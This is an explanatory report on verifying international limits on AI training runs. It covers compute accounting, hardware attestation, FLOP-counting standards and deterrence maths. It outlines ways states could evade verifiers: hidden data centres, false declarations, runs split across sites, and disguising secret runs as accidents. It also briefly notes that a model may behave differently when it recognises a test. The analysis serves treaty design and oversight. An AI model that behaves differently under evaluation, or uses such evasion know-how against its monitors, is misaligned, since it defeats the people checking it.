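# Compute accounting and attestation for verifying AI training runs across borders

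## What has to be checked, and by whom

Compute accounting and attestation are two methods one state could use to check how another state, and the companies on its territory, use their AI chips. "Compute" means the amount of computation used to train or run an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. Compute accounting compares the computation that a group of chips did, or could have done, with the computation needed for the work their owner declared. In attestation, a device produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its software or the work it ran.

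Compute accounting and attestation are both methods of verification, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. The agreements discussed here would limit large training runs or require states to report them. Researchers have drafted several, but no states have yet concluded one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a government may refuse to bind its own companies unless it can see that its rivals are behaving similarly. Governments can currently see little of what their rivals are doing, because the chips, data and finished models are kept in guarded buildings.

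### Training runs and inference

An AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the code that uses them. Training sets the parameters. A developer connects thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and gives each a share of the model and the data. The chips process a batch of text or other material, measure the error in the model's predictions, and calculate a small correction to every parameter. They exchange these corrections, called gradients, so that they all have the same updated parameters before starting the next batch. This cycle repeats for weeks or months. The result is a file of parameters, which anyone who holds it can copy.

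Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. A group of chips holding one copy of the model computes each answer piece by piece, without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that shapes the behaviour of an existing model.

The same chips can train a model or run it for users (inference), so a list of chips reveals little about what they are for. The traffic between chips reveals more, because chips in a training run have to exchange gradients constantly, while copies of a model serving different users exchange little. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base one proposal on this difference. Chips would be wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that are fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. The difference has since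 become less clear, because developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many trial answers and the training favours those that score well. A stretch of a training run can therefore look a lot like inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a large use of compute as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. For example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days come to 10.8 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade verification might spread a run over many sites, each with a modest number of chips. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat scattered chips under a single owner's control as one cluster. They exclude smaller uses, partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary computers and partly because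 most methods have error margins too wide to detect small violations.

### The prover, the verifier and the declaration

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the chips and has to show that it keeps the rules, and the verifier checks. Between states, the prover is a government together with its companies. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes as a worst case that the prover's government and all its companies collude to cheat, and that the verifier would use any inspection to steal weights, code and training data. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state is both prover and verifier. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's nuclear forces directly, but a third body can also do the checking. The International Atomic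 Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, describes itself as an "objective international auditor" acting for states in general.

Checking starts with the prover's declaration of which chips it has and what work they did in a given period. Baker and colleagues say the part about use would cover model weights, training code, training and usage data, and some intermediate results, which are most of what an AI company has to protect. They consider the part about ownership less sensitive. A list of sites might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues are more concerned, because armed forces that come to depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are.

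Nearly all the good evidence a verifier could use is secret. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has blocked verification before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have needed deep access to civilian biotechnology firms, including their trade secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would learn about his regime's security apparatus and use that knowledge to attack the regime. The tradeoff is more severe the more a check reveals beyond whether a party complied, and a check that reveals nothing else may avoid the tradeoff entirely.

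Many current designs try to get near that ideal with commitments. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of data. It is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the data, and nobody can feasibly recover the original from it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the prover would keep the data. Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the prover would have to produce the matching data inside a secure computing facility, where the verifier's programs would examine the data and only the result would leave.

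### Four claims

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into checking four claims: the prover did the declared work as stated, that work has the properties the rules require, the known data centres did nothing else, and no hidden data centres exist. If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place, because the prover declared every large use of chips, described it truthfully and was allowed to carry it out. For each claim, a standard would need something to measure, something to certify and a source of evidence.

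| Claim | What to measure | What to certify | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover did the declared work as stated | Whether the declared code and data, on a second run, give the declared result | This model or output came from this code and data | Commitments from the time of the work; re-execution of random samples; signed records from chips |
| The declared work has the required properties | Whatever the rule names: training FLOP, scores on a risk test, the presence of banned data | The model, data or code passes the agreed test | Tests inside a facility that protects both sides' secrets |
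| Known data centres did nothing else | Total chip-hours or operations at each site, set against the total that declared work explains | The unexplained remainder is too small for a violation | Power readings; copies of network traffic; chip logs |
| No hidden data centres exist | Number, place and owner of chips, from factory to scrapyard | Chips outside the register are too few for a violation | Production and sales records; inspections; satellite images; whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |

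Each claim rules out a different way of cheating. A prover might describe a forbidden run as a harmless one. It might describe the run truthfully and hope nobody notices prohibited material in the training data, such as certain biological sequences. It might leave a run on registered chips out of the declaration, or use chips the verifier doesn't know about.

A sensible cheat picks the route with the least risk, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. If the verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat would hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught. A prover could also split a violation between declared and hidden chips, with each share too small to stand out. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold in the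 rule.

The claims also depend on each other. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of what a power meter can reveal about hidden work, has to assume that the declared computation ran. If the prover declares a run that never happened and uses the electricity for a secret one, the meter could still show a plausible total. Someone must therefore confirm the declared work by other means, such as re-execution, before using the leftover power to judge whether there was hidden work.

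Two of the four claims are negative, and negative claims are much harder to support. A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that no team anywhere is doing a certain kind of work, it would have to account for every team. Harack and colleagues argue that it helps that computing power is finite and its quantity roughly known, because the more of it the declared work accounts for, the less remains for anything else. The remainder can still be substantial. Over ninety days, 100,000 registered chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If verified work accounts for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 10.8 million are enough to keep 5,000 chips busy for the whole period.

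That sum works only for chips on the register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on verifying compliance at monitored facilities than on finding unmonitored ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other building. They report that public sources have located the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The search behind that figure looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined government would find more, but it would have a wide gap to close.

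Verifiers of AI training runs need to look for undeclared runs as well as check declared ones, a lesson nuclear inspectors learned late. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked the material and sites that states had declared. After Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light, the agency's board concluded that the IAEA had the right and the duty to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

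### Counting standard, attestation standard, agreement

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate counting standards, methods of proof and obligations. A counting standard defines how to calculate the number of FLOP in a training run, including which operations and stages of training count and how to treat work that the chips repeat. With a good standard, two engineers who examine the same run will arrive at the same total, but they still have no assurance that the run they examined is the one that took place.

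An attestation standard specifies what a device signs, with what key, and how an outsider checks the signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says a developer could use such evidence to demonstrate properties of its work to a regulator without revealing the model's architecture, training data or weights. Experts disagree about whether chips can provide this evidence reliably against a hostile state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

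The parties use the agreement to set the limit, name who checks and decide what follows a breach. Suppose a treaty requires notice of any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The counting standard lets both sides work out whether a run with a given model and quantity of data crosses that line. Attestation, or some other evidence, supports the claim that the run actually used that model and data. Both are needed, because a careful count could be based on an invented run, and the record of a run that breaks the limit can still carry a valid signature.

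Cankaya doubts that compute totals will be enough. If the rule is that developers may deploy only approved models, or must keep a model's written reasoning readable to human supervisors, verifiers can learn very little about compliance from the number of FLOP in the training run. In the working paper, Cankaya therefore asks for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. That is a heavy demand, and less evidence would probably be enough for a treaty that only capped the size of training runs. Even then, confirming a run's size would not show whether the cap keeps dangerous capabilities in check, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate and unsolved problem.

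### How much cheating the verifier has to catch

No verifier will account for every chip-hour. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has allowed perfect verification, yet states have still signed arms treaties. States need to know how likely a violation is to be discovered.

Cryptographers call a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught a covert adversary. Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced the term in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which deals with parties that distrust each other and want to compute something jointly from private inputs. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the protocol and at worst tries to learn extra from the messages ("semi-honest" parties), or that a cheat will do anything at all ("malicious" ones). Protection against malicious parties was possible in principle, but it usually required too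 much computation to be practical. The covert adversary falls between these two types, and Aumann and Lindell thought it described many business, political and diplomatic settings fairly well.

Their guarantee depends on a number ε, the deterrence factor, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a party follows a strategy that would let it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. The guarantee has to scale with p because a party that cheats only one time in 100 can be caught only that one time. A party can still cheat, and if it isn't caught, it may learn the other side's secrets.

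In exchange, the protocol becomes cheap. In one of their constructions, one party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one of them, picked at random, to see whether they are sound. The parties also split each private input bit into m random shares. The deterrence factor is then

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m)).

The first bracketed term is the chance that a single bad copy is among those opened. ε is 1/2 with three copies and three shares, and about 9/10 with ten of each.

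Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties and says that deterrence requires q × C > G, where q is the probability of detection, C is what a state would lose if exposed, and G is what it expects to gain by cheating. The verifier therefore needs a probability of detection above G/C. If exposure would lose a state four times what it hopes to gain, any chance of detection above one in four is enough.

Random checks can achieve high detection rates at modest expense. Cankaya and colleagues calculate, for their fingerprinting device, that if a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 3,200 checks, that chance is 96 per cent if one record in a thousand is false and 27 per cent if one in ten thousand is, regardless of the total number of records. The verifier will therefore probably catch large-scale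 cheating but often miss small-scale cheating, which is tolerable as long as the undetected amount is too small to matter. How small that must be is unsettled, and Cankaya puts the question to readers.

Nuclear safeguards similarly aim for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection, according to the IAEA rules quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Timing matters at least as much for AI, because a finished model is a file, and a verifier that discovers the training run a year later cannot undo the copies. But Harack and colleagues note that the prover has reason to prefer delay, since withholding the data for a while eases its security concerns.

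The covert-adversary model applies only partly to data centres. Aumann and Lindell could prove their ε, but for a data centre's hardware and guards, someone has to estimate it by trying to defeat the system. Cankaya concedes that a state can rehearse its attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment. Any realistic penalty may also be too small to deter a government that expects a secret AI model to give it a decisive military lead, and the covert-adversary model does not cover a government that is ready to break the treaty openly.

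False alarms are the other difficulty. In Aumann and Lindell's model, the honest parties announce cheating only when it has occurred. In a real data centre, a fingerprint that fails to match could come from a secret run, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A cheat can pass off a secret run as an accident, but a verifier that treats every accident as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly close investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not say which steps both sides would accept.

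## Why compute is the quantity chosen, and the case against it

An AI treaty could limit data, research, or what finished models can do. Most verification research focuses on compute instead, largely because a rival government has a better chance of measuring it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard argument: outsiders can detect large-scale use of compute, governments can keep chips from particular users, engineers can measure what chips do, and a few firms dominate the supply.

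### From chips to capability

AI chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, refuse to export them or keep them in a guarded building, measures that work poorly for files. Very few factories can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the specialised memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits also come from a handful of suppliers. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff argue that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI staff have written much of the recent work on compute limits, including some of the sharpest criticism of them.

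A large training run needs many chips at once. Barnett puts the number at 10,000 or 100,000 to train a leading model, but only a few to run it afterwards. A run of that size is a billion-dollar industrial project, and its chips turn a great deal of electricity into heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging promising because this heat is difficult to mask.

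Compute can also be checked earlier, since a verifier can count chips and operations before there is a model to test. Checking after training may be too late because weights are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and a drive with twice that capacity cost about $90 in 2024. Even a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to convince a rival that it had done so. The UN board describes a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

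The last step in the argument is that compute tracks capability. The UN board reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which amounts to a millionfold increase, and the most capable models have tended to come from the largest runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional model of the relationship:

C = A × T

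An AI system's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the growth in a capability index that training compute doesn't explain. If efficiency stayed constant, a cap on training compute would also cap capability. Most objections to compute limits are either that efficiency keeps rising or that training compute leaves out computation that matters.

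### Data, algorithms and people

Baker and colleagues compare compute with the other things a developer needs by asking whether each has few uses outside large-scale AI and whether it takes up much physical space. If a resource has few other uses, inspectors can follow it without prying into unrelated business.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
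| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Algorithms distinguish large AI projects from other activity as well as chips do, since leading companies increasingly use their own methods mainly for large projects. But an algorithm is a small file, and an inspector who searched every office computer for one would also see everything else stored there. Datasets are also easy to copy, and developers of small models use similar ones. Electricity use is easy to detect, but it is hard to tell whether it comes from AI training because many other industries use electricity too.

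People are the most plausible alternative to compute as the quantity to track. The public credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the field that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to a country that refuses inspections, and a verifier could learn little from a headcount about the size of the model they were building.

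The case for chips has weak points too. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty must either cover them, limit what they can do or accept a gap in coverage. The UN board notes that chips are politically contentious because they are easy to withhold, and some countries already restrict their export. A state subject to those restrictions may see a proposal to register chips as a further restriction.

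### What other kinds of evidence can add

A verifier cannot tell from a FLOP total whether a model can write attack code or deceive its users. Capability evaluations, which are structured tests of a model, address that question directly. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University would put them at the centre of verification. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) proposes replicable tests by third parties before release and tamper-evident records afterwards of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. The proposal includes no compute limit. Dong also complains that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy.

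Dong nonetheless wants rivals to build the means of verification before they trust each other, as the Cold War powers did. Other senior Chinese academics, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in the 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Harack and colleagues cite on the need for AI verification.

Evaluations have their own problems. MIRI judges in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Dong acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Verifiers also can't test a model they don't know exists, and testing public products won't uncover one that a government keeps for itself. Compute records can point to such a model, because training it required chips.

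People can reveal things that neither tests nor meters can, such as an official's order to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly meet the verifier in person and read selected parts of their employer's declaration on a screen that neither side's representatives can see. The employee can then report a false declaration without showing the verifier any code. Rewards may help, and Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million.

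Interviews may catch people who don't want to confess, since people who agree on a false story have to tell it consistently. National intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But other countries may be unable to check an agency's evidence, and Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could supply reliable, continuing detail about everything a rival's data centres compute.

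Baker and colleagues want six separate layers of verification: security features on the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to check all four claims that make up compliance, so that the others still work if one fails. Suppose three layers each miss half of all violations. If they fail independently, together they miss one in eight, but if the same trick defeats all three, they still miss half.

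Human sources also protect the technical layers, because a state needs specialists to corrupt a chip design or fake a computation, and any of them might reveal the scheme. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough that a verifier might reach most of them.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these sources. Baker and colleagues treat them as full layers of verification, but say it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. Harack and colleagues think they are quick to set up but less suitable as an independent support for an agreement. Automation will probably weaken them, because a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential witnesses.

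### Better algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. How long a compute limit lasts depends heavily on that rate. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have an international authority monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the compute needed to train an equally capable one would fall below that threshold in about eight years at the low rate and in a little more than two at the high rate.

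Some evidence suggests that small runs benefit less than these figures imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* credits Gundlach and colleagues with showing that past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large runs, so the simple formula C = A × T is wrong. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while T is greater than A. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 would lift capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further would have no effect. A cap on compute alone would then eventually stop progress.

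The same paper offers a less favourable explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. A cap would give them strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Data from a period of rapidly growing compute cannot show which explanation is right, so designing a treaty around the favourable one would be rash.

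One reply is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. This works for a while, but the verifier has to inspect ever smaller clusters, and Barnett accepts that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time to prepare, they could restrict chip production or the large experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms.

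Barnett goes further and argues that states wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need to restrict some research, which is much harder to verify than a count of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers describes a study by Scher of more than 20 ways to verify such restrictions, including automated reviews of training code, international search warrants and ordinary intelligence work. Scher considers whistleblower protection the easiest to introduce because it needs no new technology. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research, and controls on human researchers become less effective as AI systems take over the research.

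### Computation outside the main run

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Alexander's argument that cheap open models with strong reasoning have made the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "structurally obsolete" for identifying systemic risk. It also cites Puri, who found that models far below such thresholds can be dangerous, but that lowering the thresholds enough to catch them would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

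Distillation needs a capable model to copy, so a cap on large training runs would slow the supply of new models to distill but would not affect those that already exist. The protection a cap gives therefore depends partly on when it starts.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty, since a developer can use it to improve an existing model considerably after the main run. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training, including of models that predate the agreement. Choosing that number involves a good deal of guesswork. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the link between compute and capability has been studied fairly well for the main run but is much less certain for later training and inference.

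Inference is the more awkward problem, because a developer can improve a model's performance without further training. The model can write out longer reasoning, make many attempts at a question or work through a task with software tools, and a limit on training compute would not count the extra computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach the level of leading models in this way.

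Barnett replies that dangerous results may need so much inference that only large clusters can provide it, and a treaty would already have inspectors watching those. Compute accounting helps because a verifier that reconciles all of a site's chip-hours will count inference along with training. This reply holds only as long as the amount of inference needed stays large. *Beyond Training* warns that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for high-capability inference, so a detector set to today's amounts would gradually stop working. Once a model is dangerous with ordinary use, a few chips are enough to run it. Barnett would therefore much rather prevent the training than police the model's use afterward.

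### Training across many sites

A large training run no longer has to take place in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, a developer uses several clusters, while decentralised training relies on contributions from a community of participants. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, but a government can still place obligations on a single developer, which may not be possible with a loose community.

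Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that thresholds for clusters should cover memory as well as compute, and that states should back them with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. Barnett would try a memory limit first. If that proved insufficient, governments could monitor smaller clusters, which would require more inspections in more places. Distributed training thus weakens the claim that big runs are easy to detect, and makes verification depend more on knowing who has the chips.

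### Whether a coarse limit is worth having

Cankaya's doubt about compute totals would remain even if algorithms never improved. Cankaya thinks the rules the United States and China might agree on include a ban on certain uses of AI, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to detect would be a state's use of an approved model for one of these purposes. The model can use the same amount of compute whether it is used to serve customers or to commit fraud, so even a perfectly accurate total would not distinguish the two.

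Defenders of compute limits mostly make a more modest claim. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls thresholds imperfect but among the best options currently available for identifying potentially high-risk models and triggering further scrutiny. On this view, the threshold is an initial filter, and later tests assess the models more precisely. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and foreign policy, calls monitoring training compute the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI.

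Coarse rules are also easier to check. Baker and colleagues point out that if a treaty capped only how much computing power each state may own, the verifier would need declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters. It would not have to learn what any chip was doing, so the prover could keep its models, data and code private.

Arms control negotiators have settled for partial limits before. The War on the Rocks article recalls that they failed to agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. The figures the two sides had argued over were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not numbers supplied by seismologists. Setting a compute cap would require a similar judgement, and would also gamble that nobody can build a catastrophically dangerous model below the cap.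 That may be acceptable in a treaty meant to slow the largest projects, but a compute cap is the wrong instrument for preventing misuse of existing models.

### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues try not to rely on favorable assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly, which concedes two of the main objections to compute limits. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. They then ask which kinds of agreement states could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

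| Agreement | Now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
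| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states could verify with existing hardware are therefore mostly about sharing and pooling. They resemble earlier deals on civilian nuclear energy or the European Coal and Steel Community, and they are politically limited because the giver must accept some risk that the receiver will misuse what it gets. By contrast, spying alone cannot verify a rule about what happens inside data centres, such as a limit on training runs, so the prover has to cooperate.

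The "yes" after five years depends on governments funding that cooperation. Harack and colleagues describe two technical routes. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that isolates a workload from the machine's owner. The other uses new devices that fingerprint network traffic. Both need a neutral data centre that the rivals would build and guard together. The devices might take only months of focused work to design and install, but that estimate is optimistic because two hostile governments would each have to trust the equipment. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network route at scale remain largely unknown.

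## Defining and counting training compute

Before two states can check compliance with a limit on training runs, they have to agree on how to measure a run's compute. An engineer can calculate how many operations the model's training requires or how many the chips performed. The two results are usually close, but a run can be within the limit by one method and over it by the other.

### Counting from the model

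Nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP.

The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the chips now do two. One finds how the error depends on a layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the chips need in order to correct the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token, making 6 in all:

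C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The result was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage, so it undercounts more as passages get longer. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) calculates that attention increases compute by a fraction of roughly s / (12 × w), where s is the passage length in tokens and w is the width of the model's layers. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 4 per cent for passages of 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds for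 passages of 131,000. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) cite the same paper but have companies compare the passage length with the model's total number of parameters. Every large language model passes that test, so a company could follow the guidelines and still undercount a run on very long passages.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so N should include only the parameters active for a given token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and trains on 10 trillion tokens, the run takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high.

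### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that rate the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent, because chips often wait for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

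"Utilisation" has more than one meaning, mainly because of a technique called recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a great deal of memory. Developers therefore often discard some of them and have the chips calculate them again later. Model FLOP counts the operations the training needs once, while hardware FLOP also counts the repeats. This gives two measures:

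- Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is model FLOP divided by the most the chips could have done in the same time.
- Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is hardware FLOP divided by the same maximum.

The hardware formula gives model FLOP if U is the MFU and hardware FLOP if U is the HFU. The Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying MFU or HFU. Nvidia's monitoring software reports a third kind of utilisation, the share of time a chip is busy, however slowly it is working.

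### A worked example

Take a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token, with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Its training requires

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ model FLOP.

Recomputing every forward pass doesn't change the finished model, but the chips do 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP. The run then exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP if the rule counts hardware FLOP, but not if it counts model FLOP.

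Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent MFU it does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the run takes about 6.3 million chip-hours. A cluster of 5,000 chips would finish it in 53 days. With full recomputation the HFU is 53 per cent, and the monitoring software might show the chips as busy 90 per cent of the time. Someone who used 90 per cent instead of the HFU in the hardware formula would report 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the model FLOP.

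Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. Averaging helps when the difference comes from measurement error. In the example, if the hardware figure included recomputation, the mean would be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the limit, but the two figures would differ only because they counted different things, so the parties would first have to agree on what to count.

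### Seven principles for a standard

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out to design a count that developers cannot easily manipulate and that does not discourage safety work. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the money and compute that a project spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out what it cost others to produce existing, openly available resources.
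3. Leave out work that developers do only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The sixth principle deals with developers substituting money for compute, or compute for money. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by paying people to write text, which is expensive but takes no compute, or stay under a cost threshold by generating text with machines, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A cost threshold would be less useful between states, because a government can set the price at which its own companies buy chips and electricity. The seventh principle would also be harder to follow in a treaty, because Casper and colleagues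 suggest quarterly or half-yearly revisions, and a rival would have to agree to each one.

The third principle, the most contentious, would let a developer leave out of its count, for example, the training that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer could show with an auditable justification that this training did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption because the same technique often improves both safety and capability. Their advice seems right for a treaty, where the two sides would have to agree about the effects of training methods that neither wants to reveal.

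### Number precision and recomputation

Chips can represent numbers with 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and each halving lets them do about twice as many operations per second. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that every operation be counted equally, regardless of precision, and the Commission has adopted the same rule. The main argument is that capability depends much more on the number of operations than on their precision. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same FLOP, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

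Under this rule, a verifier who works from chip-hours has to know the numerical precision to convert them into FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the example run would take about 3.2 million chip-hours instead of 6.3 million. Where the precision is unclear, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest format in use, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it.

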